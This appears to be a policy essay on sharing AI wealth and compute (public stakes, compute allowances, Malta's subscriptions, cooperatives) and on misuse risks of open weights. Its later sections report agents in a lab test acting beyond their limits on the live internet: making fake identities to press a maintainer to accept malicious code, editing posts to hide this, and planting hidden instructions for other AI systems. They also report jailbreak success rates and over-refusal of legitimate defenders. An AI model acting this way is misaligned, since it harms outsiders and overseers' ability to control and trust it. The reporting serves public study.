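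Norway shows that size and good management can matter more than individual ownership. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, enough to pay every Norwegian the $12,000 a year in the table. The government instead spends a smaller part of the returns, around 3% of the fund's value a year, on public services, so Trammell and Ho class the fund as closer to basic services than to basic capital.

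Britain's experience suggests that personal accounts are harder for a government to take back. From 2003 it gave children a Child Trust Fund account with a starting payment that families could add to. A new government ended the scheme for newborns in 2011, but the more than six million children who already had accounts kept them. Berggruen and Gardels report that the accounts were worth £9 billion in 2023, of which the government had contributed £2 billion. However, the average account was worth about £1,400, and hundreds of thousands of young adults have not claimed theirs.

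### Vouchers in Russia and Czechoslovakia

The largest attempts to turn whole populations into shareholders took place after the fall of communism. Ownership became concentrated again within a few years in both Russia and the Czech lands, though in different ways.

In October 1992 the Russian government began giving every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, which they could exchange for shares in state companies. Vouchers were easy to sell, and many people who needed money sold theirs straight away, often for less than $20. Others put them into investment funds, some of which disappeared with the money. Most companies also let managers and workers acquire a controlling stake on special terms, and managers later bought out many of the workers. From 1995, the government handed large stakes in oil and metals companies to a small group of bankers, formally as security for loans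 and at very low prices. The state had kept these shares, so this transfer did not result from citizens selling too cheaply.

Czechoslovakia charged adults 1,035 crowns, about a week's pay, for a book of vouchers to bid with. Few people signed up at first. Then Viktor Kožený, a businessman, advertised that his Harvard Capital and Consulting, which had no link to the university, would pay anyone who invested through it ten times the price of the book. More than eight million people took part in the 1992 round, and they gave about 70% of their voucher points to investment funds. Most of the largest funds belonged to banks in which the state still held large stakes. Some fund managers stripped companies of their assets, which Czechs called tunnelling, and small shareholders had almost no legal protection. Kožený left the country, and a Czech court later convicted him of fraud in his absence.

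A ban on selling, like the one Growiec and colleagues recommend, would have stopped Russians from parting with their vouchers for a few dollars. It would not have helped the many Czechs who kept a claim on a fund but lost control of the companies and much of the value, nor would it have prevented Russia's loans-for-shares deals. Modern index funds are cheaper, more open and better regulated than anything either country had, and share prices for large AI companies are public. But whoever manages a scheme for hundreds of millions of people would still hold enormous power, whereas Czech investors could at least choose among hundreds of funds.

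### Tying incomes to AI companies

People whose jobs are at risk from AI have a good reason to own shares in it, since the shares should rise if their wages fall. Growiec and colleagues cite this insurance as an advantage of basic capital. The news site Futurism argued instead that OpenAI's fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. If Sanders's $7 trillion fund lost half its value, a 5% payout would fall from about $1,030 to $515 a person. Workers who lost their jobs in a crash caused by disappointing AI would lose part of their dividend at the same time. Sanders's office says that the companies would bear such losses rather than the government. That is true of the initial cost, since the government would pay nothing for the shares, but households that had come to rely on the dividend would also lose money.

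Holding shares in every industry would reduce the risk and might also capture more of the gains. If chips and robots earn nearly all income, as Growiec and colleagues expect, a fund that held only AI model companies would miss most of the wealth. Sanders's bill also covers chips, data centres and robots, but not the land, energy and ordinary businesses that could gain from cheap AI.

### A regulator that shares the profits

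A government that owns half of the AI industry has a financial reason to go easy on it, just as American states advertise the lotteries they run. If its citizens had been waiting for a dividend, a government might have hesitated to send Anthropic the order that shut off Fable 5 in June 2026, whether or not the order was wise. The commentary on Altman's 5% offer criticizes it as intended to have this effect, by giving everyone an interest in AI companies' profits.

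Sanders sees the stake as a way for the public to slow AI development through the commission's votes. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger would depend on the commissioners and on how many households needed the payments. Governments already share in AI profits through corporate tax, so the conflict isn't entirely new. But a tax spreads the government's interest over all companies, and cheques from an AI fund would make voters much more aware of their own interest in AI profits.

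Norway's oil fund avoids most of this problem by investing only abroad and holding no more than 10% of the voting shares in any listed company. The United States could not easily copy the rule against domestic investment, because the world's most valuable AI companies are American.

### People without a claim

Most countries have no leading AI company to take a stake in. Growiec and colleagues point out that when foreigners own a country's AI and machines, the income from them leaves the country. The country's government could still tax sales or buy foreign shares, but poor countries don't have the money to buy shares. If the 5% stake in a $1.75 trillion company were divided among the world's 8.2 billion people, each person's share would be worth about $11 and pay 43 cents a year.

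Sanders's bill makes this omission hard to defend. It bases the public's claim on AI's use of humanity's collective knowledge, including books, songs and conversations, and says that AI's wealth "must benefit humanity". But it would pay only people in the United States. By that reasoning, a Kenyan journalist whose articles helped train a model has the same claim as an American one. Sharing the income across borders would need either agreements between governments, which are hard to enforce against the country where the companies are, or a fund set up by the companies themselves, with rules that treat foreigners equally.

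### Shares without an agent

Dividends would not give anyone control over an AI. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, shareholders lost access along with every other customer. A public commission with half of the votes in every AI company might be able to demand longer notice before providers retire a model, or forbid agents to favour sponsors, which would help everyone who rents AI. But seven commissioners would decide for 340 million people, and a citizen who disagreed could only write to them or wait for the next election.

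A large enough dividend could still buy some independence from AI providers. At a 4% return, Sanders's fund would earn $824 a year for each person. That is about $69 a month, almost exactly the monthly cost of a $2,500 graphics card spread over three years. A family of four would have enough for the card, its electricity and a rented model for difficult jobs. Altman has also suggested giving people, instead of money, a share of computing power that they could use themselves or sell.

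## Giving everyone an allowance of compute

Altman popularised universal basic compute, the idea of giving everyone an allowance of computing power, and has changed the proposal a good deal since.

### From a slice of compute to a stake

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) proposed taxing companies and land to share out some of the wealth that AI would create. According to Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, he also funded a trial that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week and spent more on health care and education, but their well-being improved only briefly.

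In May 2024, before those results came out, Altman told the All-In podcast that the future might look more like "universal basic compute". According to TechSpot, he said everyone would get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", meaning time on a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. "You own like part of the productivity," he added, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. But people with time on a model would have a claim to a service, and OpenAI's shareholders would still own the profits from selling it to everyone else.

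By July 2025 Sam Altman was talking about "universal basic wealth", according to TBPN Digest's *Sam Altman on Theo Von* (2025). Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* describes a version in which he would divide the world's AI capacity into tokens and give one trillion to each of eight billion people, who could trade them, sell them or pool them for a project. Weeks reports that in spring 2026 he said he believed in basic income less than he once had and proposed "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". Compute and equities are very different things to own, since a share can pay an income to someone who has no use for AI.

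### Tokens, chip-hours or hardware

An allowance could be tokens for one provider's model, like credit with a phone company. The provider would choose the model, run the machines and decide when to retire either.

The allowance could instead be hours on any chip, like a voucher that several hosts accept. The holder would pick a host and load a model, most likely an open-weight one. Goodman (2026) doesn't discuss vouchers in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, but the common-carrier duties she wants for compute would make them more useful. Companies would have to serve all customers on equal terms, as railways and telephone companies had to. She cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, so a voucher they could refuse would be worth little.

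The third possibility is legal title to a chip, or to a fraction of a server. Altman seems unlikely to favour putting the chips in people's homes. *Sam Altman wants to take your RAM* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes him as calling it "quite terrible" for everyone to keep scarce memory in their own computers and use it 5% of the time. His arithmetic is sound, since a gaming card in use 5% of the time costs about twelve times as much per hour of use as one in use 60% of the time. But an owned chip could be kept in a data centre and rented out whenever its owner wasn't using it, though the owner would then depend on the data centre.

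| What people receive | If prices fall | As chips age | If the provider fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on one model | The tokens sell for less | The provider replaces the chips | The tokens may become worthless |
| Hours on any chip | The hours sell for less, but each may produce more tokens | The holder loses if the hours are on a named chip, and the host if they are on current ones | Other hosts accept the hours |
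| Title to hardware | The machine earns less | The owner pays for a new one | The owner keeps the machine but needs another host |

In a bankruptcy, people with prepaid tokens would normally join the unsecured creditors, who often recover little. People with title to a machine could claim it if the records showed which one was theirs, but someone who owned a hundredth of a server could not physically remove that share. Chip-hours are safe from the failure of any one host, but they are only as reliable as the body that pays the hosts.

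### When the price halves every year

Suppose a million tokens sell for $10 in the first year and the price halves every year after that. Suppose also that better software lets an existing chip produce 50% more tokens each year. The table compares three yearly allowances that start with the same value: 100 million tokens, the chip-hours needed to produce that many tokens in the first year, and $1,000 to spend on compute.

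| Year | Price per million tokens | Value of 100 million tokens | Value of the chip-hours | Tokens that $1,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 100 million |
| 2 | $5.00 | $500 | $750 | 200 million |
| 3 | $2.50 | $250 | $563 | 400 million |
| 4 | $1.25 | $125 | $422 | 800 million |
| 5 | $0.63 | $63 | $316 | 1.6 billion |

Over the five years, the budget would total $5,000, and someone who sold everything would get $1,938 for tokens or $3,051 for chip-hours. People who used their tokens would get as much help in the fifth year as in the first, but the tokens would save them only $63 that year. Other people would probably be using far more tokens by then, so holders would fall behind in any dispute where the amount of compute matters.

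An issuer could avoid this by promising a share of total capacity, which is what "a slice" suggests. If capacity tripled each year while prices halved, the value of a fixed share would rise 50% a year.

Altman's trillion tokens have the opposite problem. At the $3 per million that Amazon charges for text written by Ergo, a trillion tokens would sell for $3 million, and giving that many to each of eight billion people would cost roughly 200 times the world's yearly economic output. The price would have to fall 3,000-fold, or halve between eleven and twelve times, before each person's trillion was worth $1,000.

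### Cash or compute

Trammell and Ho's comparison of capital with food stamps fits compute even better, because people use up compute, as they do food. In the textbook account, an in-kind transfer is as good as cash to anyone who would have spent at least that much on the item anyway.

With an allowance worth $50 a month, a translator who already spends $80 a month on AI would save $50, as if the allowance were cash. A parent who spends $20 would save $20 and get $30 of extra use, which might be worth only $10 to them. A pensioner who never uses AI would gain nothing. If people could resell the allowance at 80% of its price, the pensioner would get $40, and the parent could sell the unwanted $30 for $24, for a total gain of $44.

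Weeks objects that nobody can pay the rent with compute. Letting people resell their compute freely mostly answers this, but it also removes much of the reason to hand out compute, because the government could send money and save everyone the trouble of selling. She also objects that a stake designed by OpenAI would turn citizens into customers, whereas voters can change a benefit that a legislature sets. This is a good argument against tokens on a company's own model, but a weaker one against a public voucher that many hosts accept, since the legislature would control that too.

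The best practical reason for a compute allowance is that governments can buy compute cheaply in bulk. In 2025 the California State University system agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million for 18 months of a university version of ChatGPT, for some 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. That is about $1.80 a month each, compared with $20 for an individual ChatGPT Plus subscription. The two products aren't quite the same, and many of those people would never have bought a subscription, but no student could get such a price alone.

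A compute allowance would probably also get people to use AI more than the same amount of money would. The economists Justine Hastings and Jesse Shapiro found that American households spent 50 to 60 cents of each extra dollar of food stamps on food, but at most 10 cents of each extra dollar of cash. Textbook theory predicts no such difference for households that already spend more on food than their stamps are worth. Getting people to use AI more is desirable only if they currently use it too little.

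A shortage of compute might strengthen the case for giving people compute instead of cash, because part of any cash given to everyone would go to providers through higher prices. When Mexico gave some poor villages food and others cash, Jesse Cunha, Giacomo De Giorgi and Seema Jayachandran found that food prices were lower in the villages that received food, because the deliveries had added to the local supply. A compute allowance would lower prices in this way only if the government paid for new data centres, since otherwise it would just divide the same chips differently.

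Some people also think compute should be shared more equally than money. O'Malley (2026), in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and regularly reaches a limit that locks him out for hours or days. Five times the usage would cost $100 a month, which he could afford only by giving up other things. He finds this annoying, but he asks what will happen to poor people if agents come to manage money and argue with officials over benefits. The economist James Tobin argued in 1970 that societies reasonably ban trade in certain things, such as votes, because they want those things in particular to be shared equally. Compute seems to belong in that category if it decides who wins an appeal against a benefits office.

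But a ban on selling would hurt poor people the most, because they most urgently need the money for other things. A compromise would let people sell this month's allowance but not future ones. Trammell and Ho mention a similar limit, the American rule that people can't borrow against future Social Security payments.

### Subscriptions from the state

In practice, governments have mostly given people subscriptions. Malta launched its scheme in May 2026 for all citizens and residents aged 14 and over. People who finish a free online course of about two hours get a year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal Copilot, according to the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026). OpenAI (2026) says Maltese citizens abroad can also take part, and it is working with Estonia and Greece on their education systems.

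After seven weeks, more than 29,000 people had started the course and 15,839 had received a subscription, according to BusinessNow.mt's *15,839 complete ‘AI for Everyone’ programme since its launch*. By early November, about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. Those who finished made up about 6% of the population, which The Next Web (2026) puts at 540,000. The course takes only two hours and the subscription is worth $240, so most of the population apparently either didn't want one, hadn't heard of the scheme or had trouble signing up.

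The licence gives people few of the rights of an owner. According to *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)*, from MDIA, the Maltese agency that runs the scheme, it is personal and revocable, and lasts 12 months with no promise of renewal. Holders may not sell it, rent it out, pledge it or give it away. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, said at the launch that "Intelligence is becoming a national utility". The licence is less secure than a utility service, though, since an electricity company generally can't stop serving a household because a year has passed.

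Maltese taxpayers can't tell whether they got a good deal, because the economy minister refused to publish the agreement with OpenAI, citing commercially sensitive information. He offered to show it in confidence to the opposition MP who had asked for it. At the full price of ChatGPT Plus, 32,000 subscriptions would cost about $7.7 million, compared with about $700,000 at the rate California State University paid.

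Companies also run such schemes on their own. More than 20,000 American veterans and departing service members claimed a free year of ChatGPT Plus from OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says 20,000 Veterans and Transitioning Servicemembers Have Claimed a Free Year* (2026). One of them used it to write a civilian résumé and practise interview answers, and called it "my career coach". In a year, an assistant can build a useful memory of someone, which makes it harder for them to leave when they have to start paying.

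### Public models and public chips

Switzerland used public money to build a model that anyone can download and keep. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code and the methods for preparing the data under the Apache 2.0 licence. The training text covered more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English.

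People who download Apertus can alter it, share it and run it for as long as they like, and a later Swiss government can't take it back. But they need hardware that can run it. By the formula for model memory, the small version takes 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and fits on a laptop, while the large one takes 35, slightly too much for a 32-gigabyte card. A nonprofit called Public AI has offered free access through a website, using donated compute. Apertus was well behind the best commercial models when it came out, so a Swiss household with a difficult tax problem would do better with a rented model.

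By late 2025, India's government was instead offering start-ups, researchers and students subsidised time on about 38,000 chips for around 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) an hour. This is the closest thing to an allowance of hours on any chip, because users choose what to run. But they have to apply with a project, and a household that wants an agent to handle its bills has no project to submit.

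Public models and public chips work best together. People with an allowance of chip hours can choose which model to run only if someone keeps publishing good weights, and those weights are of little use to people without a machine to run them on.

### Hardware in common

Households have owned expensive infrastructure together before. In the 1930s private companies found it unprofitable to run power lines to most American farms, so farmers formed cooperatives and built the lines with federal loans. About 900 electric cooperatives still serve some 42 million people. On a smaller scale, the German cooperative Hostsharing has run web servers for its members since the early 2000s. There is no well-documented case yet of ordinary households running a large AI model this way.

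Members of a cooperative usually have one vote each, whatever they paid in. They also usually get their original payment back when they leave, which works badly for chips that lose value quickly. Suppose 300 households pay $1,500 each for a $450,000 server, the server is worth half as much after a year, and 100 members leave with their $1,500. The other 200 would have a $225,000 server and a $150,000 debt, a net value of $375 each. To avoid this, the cooperative would have to reduce the value of its shares every year. It would also need savings to replace the server.

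The table sets out what people could do under each arrangement.

| Scheme | Can the holder be cut off? | Can they switch model? | Can they keep the memory? | Can they sell the entitlement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta's subscription | Yes | One choice between two services | It stays in the provider's account unless they export it | No |
| Apertus on a home computer | No | Yes | Yes, in their own files | They can sell copies, but anyone can get one free |
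| Cooperative server | Only under the members' rules | By vote | Yes, if members store their own | Usually only back to the cooperative |
| Meta's free tier | Yes | No | On Meta's machines | No |

### Meta's auction

Like the state schemes, Meta's plan would give everyone a basic service. People who wanted more compute would bid for it in a "dynamic auction", which the company says would guarantee the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". The essay gives no rules for the auction. The auction would presumably make compute cheap when demand is low, which would suit a household whose agent can work overnight.

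However, an auction measures what people are willing to pay, which depends on how much money they have. If a parent bids $2 for an hour of an agent's time to challenge a school's decision and a richer user bids $5 to re-edit holiday videos, the richer user gets the hour. Goodman adds that Meta and the other large companies would still decide how much compute to make available.

People with little money can also get cheaper AI by sharing their data. *The Ads Model for Prompts Vertically Integrates AI* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that Meta charges developers $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written for its Muse Spark 1.3 model, but 10 and 20 cents if they let Meta train on what they send. If an allowance were money to spend at such prices, people who gave up their privacy would get 12 to 21 times as much compute, and poor people would have the strongest reason to accept.

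Since 2005 Feeding America, the national network of American food banks, has auctioned donated food without favouring richer food banks. It gives each food bank artificial money to bid with, and gives more to those that serve more poor people. Food banks can save this money but can't buy more of it with real money. A public body could similarly give every person the same number of credits each month to bid for compute. Someone who saved credits for a year could then outbid almost anyone during the week of a tax dispute. Meta would have little reason to run such an auction because the credits would bring in no revenue, so a government would have to pay for the capacity.

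## Misuse and accidents when control is dispersed

If anyone can run any AI at home, fraudsters and terrorists can too. That is the main reason some people want to leave capable models with a few providers. A provider can see what its customers ask for, refuse dangerous requests, check who is making them, close accounts, and repair or withdraw a model that turns out to be unsafe. After Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic added a classifier on its own servers, which covered every customer at once.

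Skilled users can remove the safeguards that a developer trained into an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall copies already on other people's machines. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses open-weight models in its own research and lists many of their benefits. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the risk of misuse after release "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities.

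This argument is about owning model weights. Owning hardware matters less, although more chips let an attacker run more copies of a model. Owning a share in an AI company or a file of an agent's memories doesn't help anyone attack a hospital.

### A simple model of misuse

A rough estimate of the danger needs three numbers:

expected successful attacks = people with access × share who want to do harm × chance that an attempt succeeds

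Suppose ten million people can use a model and one in a million wants to cause mass harm. That makes ten attackers. If each tries once a year with a 0.1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.01 a year, or one per century. If a better model raises the chance to 1%, the figure is 0.1 a year, or one per decade. With a billion users and the better model, it is ten a year.

For AI rented from a provider, there is also a fourth number, the share of attempts the provider stops. The table holds the number of attackers at ten and varies the model and the safeguards.

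| Model | Chance of success | Attempts stopped | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, public weights | 0.1% | None | 0.01 |
| Strong, public weights | 1% | None | 0.1 |
| Strong, rented, poor safeguards | 1% | Half | 0.05 |
| Strong, rented, good safeguards | 1% | Nine in ten | 0.01 |
| Slightly older, public weights | 0.3% | None | 0.03 |

Safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten cancel a tenfold rise in the chance of success. By the same arithmetic, the slightly older public model in the last row is more dangerous than the better rented one, and would be safer only if it were less than a tenth as useful to an attacker.

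Real safeguards probably fall somewhere between the two rented rows. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by an international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. OpenAI reports that in its tests of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) aimed at getting help with hacking, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

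Astra's 91.5% refusal rate isn't enough if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would get past Astra 59% of the time within ten tries, or 23% of the time if OpenAI closed the account after three. Attempts aren't independent, and attackers can open new accounts, but these figures suggest that much of a provider's advantage comes from noticing that the same person keeps asking. OpenAI says it sets stricter limits and monitors more of the conversation for accounts it considers high risk, which nobody can do for a model running on a stranger's own computer.

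The formula overstates the danger of AI in one respect, because some attackers would succeed without it. If the ten attackers already had a 0.1% chance using a library and a search engine, the strong public model adds 0.09 successes a year. The formula also counts a stolen credit card and a pandemic as one success each, although a pandemic does far more damage.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

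The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, and he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from common materials.

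In the formula, the chance of success would then be close to 100%. If one person in a million were malicious, a world of eight billion people would suffer about 8,000 attacks. The expected number of attacks would fall below one only if fewer than one person in eight billion were malicious, which no school or police force could achieve.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably prevent crimes or solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives. His remedies are much stronger preventive policing and global governance, perhaps including constant monitoring of everyone. He recognised that a tyrant could use such powers. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but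 thought nobody could be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" gives less support to central provision of AI than it first seems to. Weapons of mass destruction that are easy to make are only one of the vulnerabilities he describes. In another, powerful states have strong incentives to use a destructive technology first, and keeping that technology in a few hands doesn't help. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, chief executive Dario Amodei likewise ranks misuse by individuals second, behind the danger of authoritarian governments building the most powerful models. He thinks that danger is the same whether or not those governments publish the weights.

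### Fraud, hacking and disease

Whether to restrict access depends heavily on how much harm a successful attack does. Suppose owning a model instead of renting one is worth $50 a year to each of ten million people, or $500 million in all. If public weights help a thousand fraudsters steal $5,000 each, the extra loss is $5 million, and restricting access for everyone would cost a hundred times as much as it saved. Banks and the police also learn from each fraud. But if the harm is a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, the 0.09 extra successes in the earlier example would cost an average of $90 billion a year, far more than the $500 million benefit of ownership.

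Hacking falls in between, because defenders can use the same models. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a model can find 60 of them. If the program's developers run the model first and fix those 60, an attacker with the same model finds nothing new. If the attacker has a different model that finds a random 60 of the original 100, about 24 of those are still unfixed. If the attacker goes first, all 60 flaws the model finds are open. So it matters who gets the model first and whether people install the fixes. A browser updates itself within days, but a hospital may run the same scanner software for ten years.

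Biology could be much worse for defenders. Amodei fears that capable models could help people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defending against them would take years even in the best case, as with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that rushed out Covid vaccines. But making a virus takes laboratory work as well as information, and in OpenAI's 2025 tests models were still much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle how much the laboratory work would hinder an attacker.

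### What the best models can do

Models have improved most clearly at cyberattacks. AISI tests them on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that the model has to break into step by step. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network with a planted route through it. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted route. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

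Two closed OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber range the first time AISI tested them on it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

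AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Nobody outside OpenAI has the models' weights, but the test shows roughly what someone with them could do at home or on rented chips for less than the price of a cheap phone. The results don't describe what an ordinary ChatGPT customer can do.

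Open-weight models have not yet matched the best closed models at hacking. Before Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, AISI tested it jointly with its American counterpart, CAISI (2026). One test asked the model to turn each of 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking. It never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this.

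Irregular, a private testing company, found similar results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in one of Irregular's sets, but Kimi K3 had no verified solutions in a harder set.

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, three months after the first model did so. The best closed models completed it in six or seven of ten. It is hard to predict whether an open model will solve Zero Energy as soon, since AISI warns that the short lag it measured earlier doesn't show that open models will match the latest jumps. If the lag did hold, an open model could solve it by the middle of 2027.

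Open models can also be very cheap to run. A long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. An attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. V4-Pro doesn't get as far, so the extra attempts are most useful against the many systems that are easy to break into.

### Testing a model before publishing it

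A developer can estimate the danger of an open release by trying to make its own model as dangerous as possible. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, then trained the model further in biology and hacking. They compared the result with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help to create known threats.

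In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one measure and lost on the rest. In outside tests it did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's best open model at the time. The extra training in hacking hardly helped. The model solved none of five simulated networks without hints, and the researchers estimated that it would need 367 tries per problem to solve three quarters of the professional-level challenges. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the model stayed below "High" capability in both areas. OpenAI then released the unaltered version.

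Part of the reasoning for releasing gpt-oss was that it added little to what people could already download. That is a sensible test for one release, but each release makes the next one easier to justify. If every new model increases the danger by 10%, ten of them multiply it by 2.6. Wallace and colleagues point out this problem and say developers should also consider the total risk.

The study's reassuring findings are also out of date. By July 2025 OpenAI was treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology, and by early 2026 a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card matched o3 on general benchmarks. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might cross the "High" line if progress continued.

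Another approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of about 7 billion parameters on data filtered to remove texts relevant to biological weapons. The models did about as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this kind of data curation among the main ways to make open models harder to tamper with.

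OpenAI had removed roughly half of some biology data from gpt-oss's training and saw no clear effect on the model's biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues probably got a different result because they removed nearly all of the material. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, and an agent that can search the web might recover some of what its training left out.

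Filtering would work much less well against hacking. Wallace and colleagues found that their model failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly and giving up too early on promising ideas. A model that gets better at long programming jobs will therefore get better at attacks too, and developers can't remove one skill without damaging the other.

Researchers surveyed 375 specialised AI tools for biology and found that only 3% had any safeguards, according to a briefing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by BISI, a British institute. The briefing also says that 23% of the best biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. General models are better protected, but the report found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when the weights are open, according to a summary by IISD, a research institute.

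### When agents cause harm by accident

AI can also do damage by accident, and central control has not always prevented this. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in its own laboratory in July 2026, when it gave agents a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models, with open internet access and the providers' hacking filters switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol.

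In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When people questioned it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts that later agents found and used. AISI found no real-world harm.

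AISI thinks the agents were mainly trying to finish the task. Faulty instructions led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within its limits, but others misbehaved even with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders, and AISI can't say to what extent they thought it was a simulation. AISI caught the problem because its security staff noticed data leaving through an anonymity network, and it stopped every run within an hour.

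A household could easily recreate most of these conditions by giving an agent a hard task and full internet access and leaving it to run overnight, and it wouldn't have a security team. Home agents are weaker than Mythos 5, so they would probably do less damage, but a future open model of similar ability would be in many homes. Home agents could also be attacked, since one of the agents in AISI's tests planted hidden instructions for other people's AI systems to read and follow. A provider can fix that sort of weakness for all its customers on the same day, while people who run their own agents have to install the fix themselves.

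OpenAI had its own accident the same month. It disclosed that models taking an internal hacking test had breached Hugging Face, the website where developers publish most open-weight models. In November, California sued the company over 80 alleged loss-of-control incidents, including this one (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*). The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that the breach counts against keeping AI in a "walled garden", since no open weights were involved.

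This case shows that a closed laboratory can cause serious accidents, and that its safety depends on competent testing as well as control of the weights. It is much weaker evidence that publishing weights is safer. If a developer with a large security staff couldn't contain its models, most of the people who might download them couldn't either. Outsiders learned of the accident because there was a single company to disclose it and to be sued. With thousands of home agents, most accidents might never come to light.

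### The case from the defenders' side

Supporters of open weights say wide access helps defenders of computer systems. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July signed by many technology companies, compares open models with open-source software. In the 1980s few people expected software to improve without tight corporate control of the code, but shared code now supports most of the internet and many US military systems. Amodei agrees with much of the letter, but disputes its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers and says the opposite is at least as likely.

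Defenders do have a real complaint about closed models. Safeguards against hacking often block them as well as attackers, because checking a program for flaws involves much the same requests as planning to exploit them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high rates of refusal from the leading models. OpenAI responded in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version for defenders it had vetted. Vetting suits a bank with a security department, but the maintainer who rejected the agent's code in AISI's incident may be a volunteer with no employer to vouch for them. That person could use an open model without anyone's approval.

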